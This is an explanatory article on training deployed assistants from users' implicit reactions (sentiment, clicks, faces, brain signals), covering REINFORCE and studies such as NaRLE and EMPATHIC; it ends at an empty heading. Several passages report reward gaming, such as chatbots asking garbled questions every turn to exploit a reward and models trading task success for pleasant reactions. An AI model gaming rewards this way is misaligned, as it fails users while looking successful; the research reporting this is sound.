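# Learning from users' implicit reactions: noisy rewards, missing feedback and online policy-gradient updates

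## How a user's reaction can change a deployed assistant

An AI assistant can keep learning from users' reactions after its release. Developers usually train assistants on judgements they have asked for, such as paid annotators' comparisons of two answers or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. But users also react without being asked, for example by saying thanks, repeating a request more sharply, undoing an edit or frowning at the screen. Developers can record these reactions and use them as training data. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a number it receives after each one.

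A user asks an assistant to rescale a recipe for six people, but the assistant rescales it for four, and the user replies, "six, not four". A second component, the reader, turns that message into a score, such as −1 for a complaint. The training software must then link the −1 to something the assistant did, in this case the wrong number of portions rather than the layout of the ingredient list. Researchers call this step credit assignment. Finally, a learning algorithm changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the same mistake slightly less likely on similar requests. A single complaint changes the weights very little, so the method depends on collecting many.

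Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs this loop on its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's use of the current version, converts their responses into rewards, computes new weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both figures measure user reactions, so they are better evidence that the loop changes reactions than that it improves the code.

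A language model with a short instruction often reads the user's reaction. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) contains one such instruction, which has two steps. The model first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort alone all count as unclear, and an unclear reaction gets no score. If the verdict is clear, the model then grades the attempt 100, 80, 20 or 0. A missing score is different from a 0, which records a failure.

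### Reactions and ratings

An implicit reaction is anything a user says, does or shows after an assistant's action, except an answer to a request for a rating. Explicit feedback is a rating, vote or comparison that somebody asked the user to give. Even a blunt reaction is therefore implicit if nobody asked for it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, give the milder example of a user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which implies that the first plot was not good enough. Implicit reactions can also be nonverbal. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded people's mouse movements and, through webcams, where they looked while reading an answer.

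Some feedback is hard to classify as implicit or explicit. In Meta's chatbot, a user can press and hold a message to attach a heart to it, as in a chat with friends. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call these hearts implicit signals in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. A heart resembles a rating because it takes one gesture and has a fixed meaning, but it counts as implicit under the definition above because nobody asked for it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer are a standing request for feedback, so a click on one is explicit even when the user clicks spontaneously.

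Requests for feedback are common. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 had some way of collecting feedback, most often thumbs buttons. The products almost always asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail.

### Why developers want unrequested reactions

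Few users rate an assistant's responses when asked. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers rated some 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. An automated analysis of their ordinary messages found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of interactions. At the Allen Institute for AI, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) reported in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* that users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of an AI research assistant's reports. They used clicks on links to papers as their main measure of success instead, partly because clicks better predicted whether a user would come back.

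These tools and their users are specialised, so the rates for a general chatbot may differ. Unrequested signals can be rare too. Han and colleagues found that about one in a thousand messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. Developers could ask for feedback more often, but Liu and colleagues point out that a request can disrupt the conversation. What developers gain depends on the kind of reaction they collect and how much of it can be interpreted.

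Cost and privacy are two further reasons to learn from users' reactions. Annotators are expensive, and a developer has to pay them again whenever users begin to send different kinds of requests. Commercial developers also often have no right to look at the data. *NaRLE* (Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes an email assistant designed for this restriction. No person may read most customer messages, but a program can detect the emotion in a reply and pass on a reward. This limits human access but leaves other privacy questions open, because the program still processes the private message.

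Jackson and colleagues see two problems with training on simulated users instead of real ones. A person is much harder to simulate than the computer they are directing, and a model of the user introduces its own errors. Real reactions avoid those errors but introduce others.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next answer. The reward is the number that the learning algorithm receives for an action. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the situations that occur and the actions the policy takes in them.

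Policy-gradient methods do this by making actions followed by high reward more probable and actions followed by low reward less probable. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for small neural networks. Its central equation is

∇J(θ) = E[ r · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and J(θ) is the expected reward with those weights. ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of slopes showing how a quantity changes as each weight increases slightly. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and r is the reward that followed. E is the average over situations and over actions drawn from the policy. After each sampled action, the algorithm adds α · r · ∇ log π(a | s) to the weights, where the learning rate α is a small positive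 number that sets the size of the step.

The logarithm makes it possible to estimate the gradient of the expected reward from samples. In a single situation s, the expected reward is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a | s) times the reward r for a. Its gradient is the sum of r · ∇π(a | s), and computing this directly would require the reward of every possible action. But ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, so ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, and the sum becomes the average of r · ∇ log π(a | s), weighted by the policy's own probabilities. The developer can estimate that average using only the actions the assistant took and the rewards that followed, without a formula for how the user thinks.

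To work through one step by hand, suppose the assistant has two possible actions, A and B, and the model holds one adjustable number, called a logit, for each. A standard formula, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. The probability of A is e^(logit of A) divided by the sum of e^(logit of A) and e^(logit of B). Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The assistant takes A, the user is pleased, and the reward is +1.

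The slope of the log-probability of A, the action taken, is 1 minus A's probability, or 0.5, with respect to A's logit, and minus B's probability, or −0.5, with respect to B's logit. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, A's logit rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and B's falls by 0.05. A's probability rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.525. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.475.

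The same praise has less effect on an action that the policy already favours. A reward of +1 would have raised A's probability from 0.9 to only about 0.902, but from 0.1 to about 0.117.

A chatbot's answer consists of many tokens, each with its own probability. Williams's episodic version of the rule handles such sequences by adding up the log-probability gradients of all the steps and multiplying the sum by the single reward given at the end. Every token in a praised answer therefore gets the same reward, including any that were wrong.

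### Adding a constant to every reward

If a developer adds the same number c to every reward, the expected gradient gains an extra term, E[ c · ∇ log π(a | s) ]. In a given situation s, this term is c times the sum of π · ∇π / π over all actions, which simplifies to c times the sum of ∇π. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the extra term is zero. The same is true if c differs between situations, as long as it does not depend on the action taken.

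In the two-action example, A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and the policy chooses each with probability 0.5. The table gives the update to A's logit after each action, before multiplication by the learning rate.

| Rewards for A and B | Push if the assistant takes A | Push if it takes B | Average push |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 (10 added) | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
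| 0.5 and −0.5 (0.5 subtracted) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average update is the same in every row, but the individual updates differ. With 10 added, they vary so much that the algorithm would need many samples to find the small difference between the actions. With 0.5 subtracted, either action gives an update equal to the average. This is why practical versions of REINFORCE subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the policy's average reward in that situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that a baseline that is independent of the action affects only the variance of the gradient estimate and introduces no bias. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the baseline.

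Williams proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average REINFORCE update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward, for any baseline of this kind. The proof assumes that the reward for a given action in a given situation always comes from the same distribution. This assumption fails when users grow more patient or more demanding over the months.

GRPO, a more recent policy-gradient method, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With only one answer, the reward equals the average, so there is no relative signal, as *R2QRec* (2026) notes for its recommendation system.

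REINFORCE itself is still in use. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes training with a REINFORCE update and a baseline for each task. The model attempts each task eight times, and a grader scores every attempt.

The average in the equation is taken over actions drawn from the current policy, so the plain update needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. Reactions to last month's version reflect last month's probabilities, so a plain update based on them no longer follows the current gradient. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for their five-hour cycle, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. They still describe the training objective as noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress.

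### Two kinds of missing information

A deployed assistant normally shows a user one answer, so it gets no reaction to the other answers it could have given. The user's complaint about a recipe for four gives no information about how they would have reacted to a version for six that left out the oven temperature. Ordinary supervised training avoids this problem because an annotator supplies the right answer, whereas a reward only evaluates the answer shown. Randomness in the policy helps, since another user with a similar request may receive the alternative, but an answer that the policy almost never gives will almost never receive a reward. The grader in the Copilot training can score eight attempts at one task, but a live user would have to read all eight to do the same.

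The other gap concerns answers that people did see. Many users read an answer and leave without reacting, which is hard to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that people often end the conversation once they are satisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a user may like an answer and still have no reason to copy it, and that some answers draw reactions more readily than others, so the recorded reactions are a skewed sample. Ratings are skewed too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of answers from Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that the people who give them are self-selected and may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly.

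Coverage is the share of an assistant's actions that receive a usable reaction. More varied answers would narrow the first gap but would not raise coverage, because a silent user has already seen the answer and left no record of an opinion. Silence also limits when the result about constants holds. If one action draws more reactions than another and the developer discards the silent cases, a number added to every recorded reward is applied to the first action more often and no longer cancels.

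## An email assistant trained on its users' emotions

The email assistant that Zhou and colleagues described in 2021 is an early example of the whole loop, from a user's reply to a change in the model's weights. The assistant schedules meetings, and users write to it much as they would to a secretary, often in a thread with the other participants. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which offered a similar service called *Scheduler* from June 2021 to September 2023. According to its web page, Scheduler interpreted emails, found a time when everyone was free and sent the meeting requests. The researchers do not name their assistant, but it was probably a preview version of Scheduler.

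### From an email to a reward

For each incoming email, a language model chooses one of three intents: modify a meeting, cancel a meeting, or "other", for emails unrelated to scheduling. The email is the situation and the chosen intent is the action. Separate software then acts on the intent and writes the assistant's reply. The policy therefore makes one choice per email, rather than one per token as a chatbot's policy does.

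Much of the text in an email thread does not concern the assistant, so the researchers' method, NaRLE, starts with a filter. It is adapted from *ScopeIt* (Suryanarayanan, Patra and colleagues, 2020), which was built for the same kind of assistant. ScopeIt estimates how likely each sentence is to be relevant to scheduling, taking the surrounding sentences into account. In one test, it stopped a phone-number extractor from picking up numbers in email signatures, and the share of extracted numbers that were correct rose from 46% to 98%.

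NaRLE filters the user's request before the model chooses an intent, and filters the user's later reply before another model classifies its emotion. The original filter, ScopeIt, discards messages that call for no action, such as a guest's "Thanks for setting this up" sent to everyone in the thread. But that sentence is relevant feedback if the guest is thanking the assistant rather than the colleague who called the meeting. Zhou and colleagues therefore modified ScopeIt to keep sentences that express emotion about the assistant's task. The classifier labels the remaining text as positive, neutral or negative, which gives a reward of +1, 0 or −1.

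Suppose a user writes, "Can we push Thursday's call with Dana to next week?" and the model chooses "cancel". The user replies, "No, I wanted to move the call! Dana, congratulations on the new job." The filter should remove the congratulations, and the classifier should label the rest as negative, for a reward of −1. Suppose also that the model had given "cancel", "modify" and "other" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One REINFORCE step on the three logits, with a learning rate of 0.1, would change these to about 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. The user named the right action, but the reward only marks "cancel" as wrong, so the step raises the probability of both alternatives, including "other", which would also have been wrong.

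A neutral reply leaves the weights as they were, because NaRLE's version of REINFORCE subtracts no baseline.

### Emotions inserted into customer emails

To train the emotion classifier, the researchers created examples of people praising or criticising the assistant. They inserted emotional feedback into customers' emails at random positions after a comma, full stop, colon, question mark or exclamation mark, and labelled the emails accordingly. They also inserted expressions of emotion that were not about the assistant and labelled those examples neutral, so the classifier had to separate anger at the assistant from anger at, say, a delayed flight.

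The team tried four language models as the classifier, and the filter improved all of them. It raised DistilBERT's accuracy from 94.45% to 95.39%, cutting its errors by about a sixth. BERT did about as well (95.42%), but the researchers chose DistilBERT because it is smaller and faster.

The researchers supplied the emotions used to calculate these figures, so accuracy on customers' own reactions could be much lower. A real customer might write only "I said Thursday", which is a clear criticism without any emotional wording. The method also needs some human labels. Annotators marked the relevant sentences in a sample of 12,737 internal emails to build the original filter.

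### Results with full, partial and wrong feedback

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether such rewards could train the intent model. They assumed how many customers would react and how many reactions would be wrong, and compared three conditions:

- **Full feedback:** every request gets a reaction.
- **Partial feedback:** 15% of requests get a reaction.
- **Partial and noisy feedback:** 15% of requests get a reaction, and a third of those reactions are wrong. Only 10% of requests thus receive a correct reward, while 5% receive an incorrect one.

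With three intents, a model that started from random guesses improved under full, partial and noisy feedback. With partial feedback, it eventually became about as accurate as with full feedback. With noisy feedback, it learned more slowly and remained less accurate.

The more practical test starts from a trained model, since few companies would release an assistant that guesses at random. The model had learned from a limited set of labelled emails and was right about 63% of the time. The researchers attribute this low accuracy to the small amount of data they could inspect and to differences between those data and the emails the product received as it grew. Starting from this model sped up learning with full and partial feedback and improved accuracy with noisy feedback.

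A harder version of the task has six possible actions, with a separate DistilBERT model deciding whether to take each one. Only six of the 64 possible combinations of their yes-or-no decisions are valid. When all six models started from random guesses, accuracy reached about 70% with either full or partial feedback, nearly 10 points higher than with noisy feedback. Models first trained on labelled emails again improved faster and ended up more accurate.

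Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion an improvement of "up to 43%" over a model trained on limited data, but they do not define the figure. It cannot be a percentage-point gain for the three-intent model, which started at 63% accuracy, because the total would exceed 100%. A relative gain of 43% would bring that model to about 90%. The figure could also refer to the six-action models, for which the text gives no starting accuracy. If it refers to the three-intent model, the gain was over a weak starting point and is little evidence of how much emotion rewards would improve a good model.

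### Random and systematic gaps

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to partial and noisy feedback. Their results support this only when missing or incorrect feedback is unrelated to the assistant's action, because the researchers set the rates themselves and apparently chose the affected requests at random.

If a wrong reaction means one with the opposite sign, a correct action in the noisy condition receives +1 two thirds of the time and −1 one third of the time, for an average reward of +1/3. An incorrect action receives −1/3 on average. The rewards still favour the correct action, but more weakly, so the noisy models may have been less accurate partly because they needed longer training.

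Users' silence is unlikely to be random. Suppose that, for one kind of ambiguous email, cancelling the meeting is right 60% of the time. One in ten satisfied users says thanks, and half of the dissatisfied ones complain. Cancelling then earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.14. If the assistant chooses "other" instead, it sends no reply, and users may arrange the meeting themselves. If no one reacts, the average reward is 0. With REINFORCE, the assistant would learn to ignore these emails even if the classifier never made a mistake. If silence were random, cancelling would earn a positive average reward and ignoring the email a negative one.

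The classifier's errors can also depend on the action. People who cancel a meeting often apologise or sound unhappy, and a classifier could mistake this for displeasure with the assistant. Correctly cancelling a meeting would then earn a lower reward than correctly rescheduling one. NaRLE's experiments did not include either problem.

Later work from the same group does not mention a live trial of the emotion rewards. In *Adapting Task-Oriented Dialogue Models for Email Conversations*, two of the researchers, Deshmukh and Lee (2022), built a new intent model for an email scheduling assistant, but trained it by supervised learning on 56,462 logged conversations. On live emails from November 2021, it was right 92% to 93% of the time, compared with 87% to 88% for the existing system. Their description of the existing system does not mention emotion rewards. A restricted group of staff could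 read users' data under privacy regulations, so human labelling was possible on this service.

A Microsoft patent first filed in 2017, with Lee among its inventors, proposed a less risky use for similar reactions. *Signal Analysis in a Conversational Scheduling Assistant Computing System* (Cheung, Monroy-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes software that detects remarks such as "This ACME Scheduling Assistant is very slow" and can then send the user a survey, alert a support worker or add the remark to a report. A misread remark might lead to an unnecessary survey, but it would not change the assistant's policy.

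### Other dialogue systems with sentiment rewards

Before NaRLE, Shi and Yu (2018) used sentiment as a reward for a spoken bus-information service in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*. They first trained a sentiment detector on 50 recorded conversations. Human annotators had judged 253 of the 517 user turns negative, 254 neutral and only 10 positive, so a system like this would have very little praise to learn from. The detector combined the sound of the user's voice, the words and events such as interruptions. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.686. NaRLE's classifier scored about 0.95 on its inserted emotions, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

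For the reinforcement learning, Shi and Yu simulated the users. In the baseline, the system earned 20 points for completing the task, lost 10 for failing and lost 1 for each further turn. The sentiment versions matched simulated turns to similar moments in real conversations. Where the matched moment showed signs of sentiment, the penalty of 1 gave way to a reward calculated from the detector's probabilities:

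−5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

Only 36% of turns had a matching sentiment. The best version also penalised repeated questions in unmatched turns, as well as interruptions by the user, and raised the final success rate from 92.4% to 94.3%. The difference was larger after about 5,000 training iterations, at 60% against 55%. Conversations also became shorter. A cruder version, which gave unmatched turns the sentiment of a randomly chosen moment, still reached 93.8%, so most of the final gain did not require a suitable sentiment for every turn. Some of the gain may have come from a heavier average penalty on long conversations.

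For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, then trained new chatbots using rewards calculated from those conversations. Ninety recruited workers rated the new chatbots on five qualities. The one trained on the sentiment of users' messages scored 15.40 out of 35, compared with 13.00 for one trained on upvotes and downvotes, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Users had voted too rarely to provide a good training signal.

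In the same experiments, some chatbots exploited a reward for asking questions by asking one in every turn, in long and garbled sentences. A penalty for departing from the original model's language prevented this. Even so, Jaques and colleagues found that chatbots trained with reinforcement learning drew better reactions from people than the original model did, but not better quality ratings.

NaRLE's experiments could not have revealed such a gap, because the assumed reactions apparently depended only on whether the intent was correct. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured sentiment and task success separately. They also scored emotions as +1, 0 or −1, but used simulated users and a language model that handles searches and bookings. A simulated user can react to several answers at the same point in a conversation,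 so the researchers could compare those answers as a group, as GRPO does.

Training a version of the language model Llama on sentiment alone raised average sentiment from 0.342 to 0.404 but cut task success from 54.7% to 49.0%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the simulated user may react well to an answer that leaves out or invents information. Rewarding completed tasks as well as sentiment brought success to 58.0% and sentiment to 0.352. Training another model, Phi, on sentiment alone raised success from 47.5% to 49.8%. The researchers tentatively suggest that different models exploit the sentiment reward in different ways.

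## What reactions reveal and how accurately they can be read

The reader, which either scores a reaction or gives it no score, can use several kinds of signal. A user may explain in a follow-up message what was wrong with an answer. Actions such as repeating a request, clicking on a result or leaving seldom show why the user took them. A camera can record a change of expression soon after the assistant acts, and scalp electrodes can record the brain's response when a person notices a mistake.

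To interpret text, researchers usually use a language model that assigns a category or a sentiment, like NaRLE's emotion classifier for emails. For faces and brain signals, they usually train a smaller neural network on recordings of people watching a machine whose successes and failures are already known. The network then estimates the probability that a new reaction followed a failure.

Some methods combine several signals. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that checks for repeated requests, users' attempts to repair a misunderstanding, negative sentiment and abandoned sessions, along with thumbs-down clicks and failed tool calls. A language model classifies whether the user was dissatisfied and outputs a confidence score. If the score is high enough, a second component looks for the cause.

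### Five kinds of feedback in chat messages

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in chat messages into five categories, four negative ones adapted from earlier research on chatbot errors and one for praise. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. The table gives the number of cases in each category, with invented examples in which a user wants a recipe for six people.

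| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Rephrasing: the user repeats or rewords the request | "Rescale the recipe to serve six people" | 37 |
| Correction: the user points out an error and how to fix it | "Six, not four" | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Request for clarification: the user asks for something the answer should have included | "And how long in the oven?" | 24 |
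| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

After the researchers removed offensive conversations and those in other languages, 223 of the 300 remained, and 77 of these (35%) contained feedback. All 223 had at least two user messages, since users can't react before the first answer. About a third of the conversations in the whole collection are that long, so probably nearer 12% of all conversations contain feedback.

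Praise made up only 9 of the 101 cases, so scoring these messages will produce mostly negative rewards. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a correction helps the user get a better answer, while thanking the model has little practical use. Praise can also be just politeness. The scorer must also decide how negative each reward should be. The researchers see a request for clarification as milder than the other negative categories, because it implies that the answer was on the right track.

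People do not always agree on what counts as feedback. A second annotator labelled 68 of the same conversations. The two annotators' agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of them. About two thirds of the conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so the rate for that group is too high. The other 34 were a random sample from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a free chatbot service, and feedback was even more common there. In contrast, Google's developers expressed a sentiment in only 8% of interactions. Much of the difference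 probably comes from the definition of feedback, since a neutral request for a missing detail counts in this taxonomy.

Feedback may also have become more common as chatbots improved. Earlier researchers found 48 chatbot errors but only 11 cases of feedback in a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people now expect more from a model and talk to it more naturally. But one older dataset is weak evidence for a trend.

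### How well language models find feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the language model Mixtral a description of the five categories and asked it to extract the feedback from the conversations they had labelled. It returned 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human labels, so its precision (the share of its findings that were right) was 43%. Its recall (the share of the real cases that it found) was 58%. It put only 38 cases in the right category, but it never labelled praise as a complaint or the reverse. If a model outputs only +1 or −1, confusing a correction with a rephrasing does no harm, but reporting feedback where there was none does.

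Some of the false alarms were debatable. In one, a user asked how the model worked, received a general explanation and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as a request for clarification, while the annotator judged it to be a new question.

Mixtral's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. When the researchers left out the categories and asked only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. It often picked out the user's original request, which came before there was any answer to react to. The researchers also asked Mixtral to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, hoping to discard doubtful cases, but it gave more than 96% of its findings a 5.

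Liu and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions and used a different model, GPT-4o-mini. When the model had to label every user message in a full conversation, its precision was 61% and its recall 36%. It did worst on praise, and only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as praise were correct. The researchers report 42% accuracy for separating feedback from other messages but 55% for the harder task of separating praise, complaints and other messages. Merging praise and complaints into one category cannot lower accuracy if the predictions stay the same, so the two figures must come from different predictions or different ways of counting.

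Both models are now old, and newer ones should follow such instructions better. But these tests compare a model's judgements with those of other people who read the conversation, who may also misjudge what the user thought. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used the users' own judgements, from 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to pick out the messages that followed those answers, 17.8% of the 824 messages.

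Each detector was scored by average precision, which is its precision averaged as it flags more and more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it read only the follow-up message. The best score, about 33%, came from a much smaller model trained on some of the labelled messages. That model scored 32% when it saw only the assistant's answer, so the user's reaction added almost no information.

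Adding context sometimes made the model worse at reading users' reactions. When Saito and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the assistant's answer as well as the user's message, its score fell to about 20%. In one example, a user received advice about a search function and replied by pasting in a different piece of code. The model treated the change of subject as dissatisfaction, but the user had been content with the answer.

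Even a very capable reader would struggle to judge satisfaction from some of these messages, because the reader sees only the wording, which may not match how the user felt. One user asking for unusual uses for a brick wrote "10 more", received ten, and then wrote "5 more". The user had marked the ten as dissatisfying, but nothing in the message shows it. In a small set of Japanese conversations, another user wrote "No" and corrected ChatGPT's misunderstanding about a television series, yet did not mark the answer as dissatisfying.

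The low scores therefore partly measure how much users leave unsaid. The dataset is also small, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have raised the trained models' scores. A developer can avoid many misreadings by scoring only clear verdicts, as the instruction in *Learning through Discernment* requires, but the assistant then learns from fewer reactions.

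### Clicks and star ratings on eBay

Asking for a rating does not guarantee a clearer signal. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) compared ratings with behaviour on eBay, where software translated product titles from English into Spanish. Customers could rate a translation from one to five stars, and the researchers collected 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Half of the titles averaged five stars.

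Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The experts also agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.12), so translations of product titles are hard even for experts to rate. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that customers may have reacted to the photograph, the product or the purchase instead of the translation.

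Using the star ratings as rewards did not improve the translation model. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 28.4 before training and 28.2 afterwards. It also scored 28.2 when the researchers assigned the ratings to translations at random.

The implicit signal came from searches. A customer typed a query in Spanish, and eBay's software translated it into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. The researchers took a click on a title as a sign that the product fitted the query, and they rewarded the model for using the customer's own words when it translated that title. Someone who searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) should see the word "candado" in the title instead of the synonym "cerradura".

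This training raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles from 46% to 68%, and BLEU from 28.4 to 34.5. But the queries accounted for only about five percentage points of the first gain and almost none of the second. The model had never seen product titles before, and training it on all of eBay's logged translations without using the queries brought the two measures to 63% and 34.4.

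The customers' behaviour was still more useful than their star ratings. It was also unusually informative, because the query recorded what the customer wanted in words that the researchers could compare with the translation. There is no such record when a user clicks a chatbot's link or leaves.

### Faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They cite research showing that the meaning of an expression varies with the situation and the person. Many spontaneous expressions also last less than half a second, and software trained on acted, exaggerated faces can miss them. Saito and colleagues cite several studies in which the emotions that human observers perceived often differed from what people felt. Scoring every smile as +1 would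 therefore introduce errors that a better camera could not remove.

EMPATHIC estimates rewards from people's facial movements without labeling their emotions. It first trains a network on a task with known rewards to learn which movements tend to accompany good and bad outcomes. The network then estimates rewards in a task where the machine isn't given them.

For the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay rose with the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research, so the participants were not deliberately teaching the taxi. Software extracted facial-muscle and head movements from the videos, and a neural network learned to predict from them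 which of the three events had occurred. The network had no information about the state of the game, so the same network could be tried on another task.

Cui and colleagues first tested how well they could read the reactions themselves. Six of them watched the participants' faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three objects from best to worst. Their mean score was 0.21, on a scale where 1 is the correct order and random guesses average 0. Only one of the six, who scored 0.57, did clearly better than chance.

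The network also ranked the objects better than chance in new recordings of the same 17 people. The researchers then tried it live with 10 new people. As each person watched, the software updated its estimate of which objects were good or bad and changed the taxi's driving to match. In 9 of the 10 sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by moving at random. In 7 sessions, the software's final estimate led to the best possible behaviour.

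The last test used a different task, in which a robot arm had to put only cans in a recycling bin. The network scored the arm's movements from the faces of 14 of the original participants as they watched, and the researchers averaged the scores across participants. The resulting ranking of eight movements correlated at 0.70 with the true ranking. This is encouraging evidence that a network that reads faces can work in more than one task, although eight movements are very few.

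The conditions were also unusually favourable. Each participant sat in a quiet room, had nothing else to watch and stood to gain or lose money. Someone using an assistant at work may frown at a colleague's email, and the system interpreting the frown would first have to determine that it had nothing to do with the assistant.

European Union law treats emotion recognition from faces and from text differently. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the sound of a voice. Since February 2025, the Act has banned such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classes them as high-risk and requires organisations that use them to inform the people affected. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November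 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. Written words are not biometric data, so software that infers emotion only from the text of a message falls outside the definition, though data protection law still applies. An employer's assistant could therefore infer annoyance from an employee's messages but not from their face. It is less clear how the definition applies to a system like EMPATHIC, which predicts a reward without naming an emotion.

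### Brain signals

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. The response is involuntary, but users have to wear a cap of electrodes for it to be recorded. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used recordings of this response from 12 people to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting any of four obstacles.

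A neural network estimated the probability, p, that a two-second recording contained an error response. The reward was 1 − p, so an 80% probability gave a reward of 0.2. Unlike a simple right-or-wrong label, this reward kept some of the uncertainty in the network's estimate. The researchers added it to ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

For most of the 12 people, the network classified recordings with an accuracy of 70% to 90%. In the last third of training, the arm completed the task in 39% of trials. With only rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions, it never succeeded in that period. With an additional hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path, it succeeded in 54% of trials. Results varied widely between runs. Kim and colleagues also report that the arm learned from the signals of people whose recordings were harder to classify.

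But none of the 12 people saw this arm. During the simulation, Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from an earlier experiment in which these people had watched a robot make mistakes. To choose a suitable recording, the software presumably needed another way to determine whether the arm had just made a mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an arm can learn from rewards with this many errors than that people's brains supply useful rewards. An observer might not produce a clear error response when the arm passes only slightly too close to a bottle.

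### The dispute over training on chat reactions

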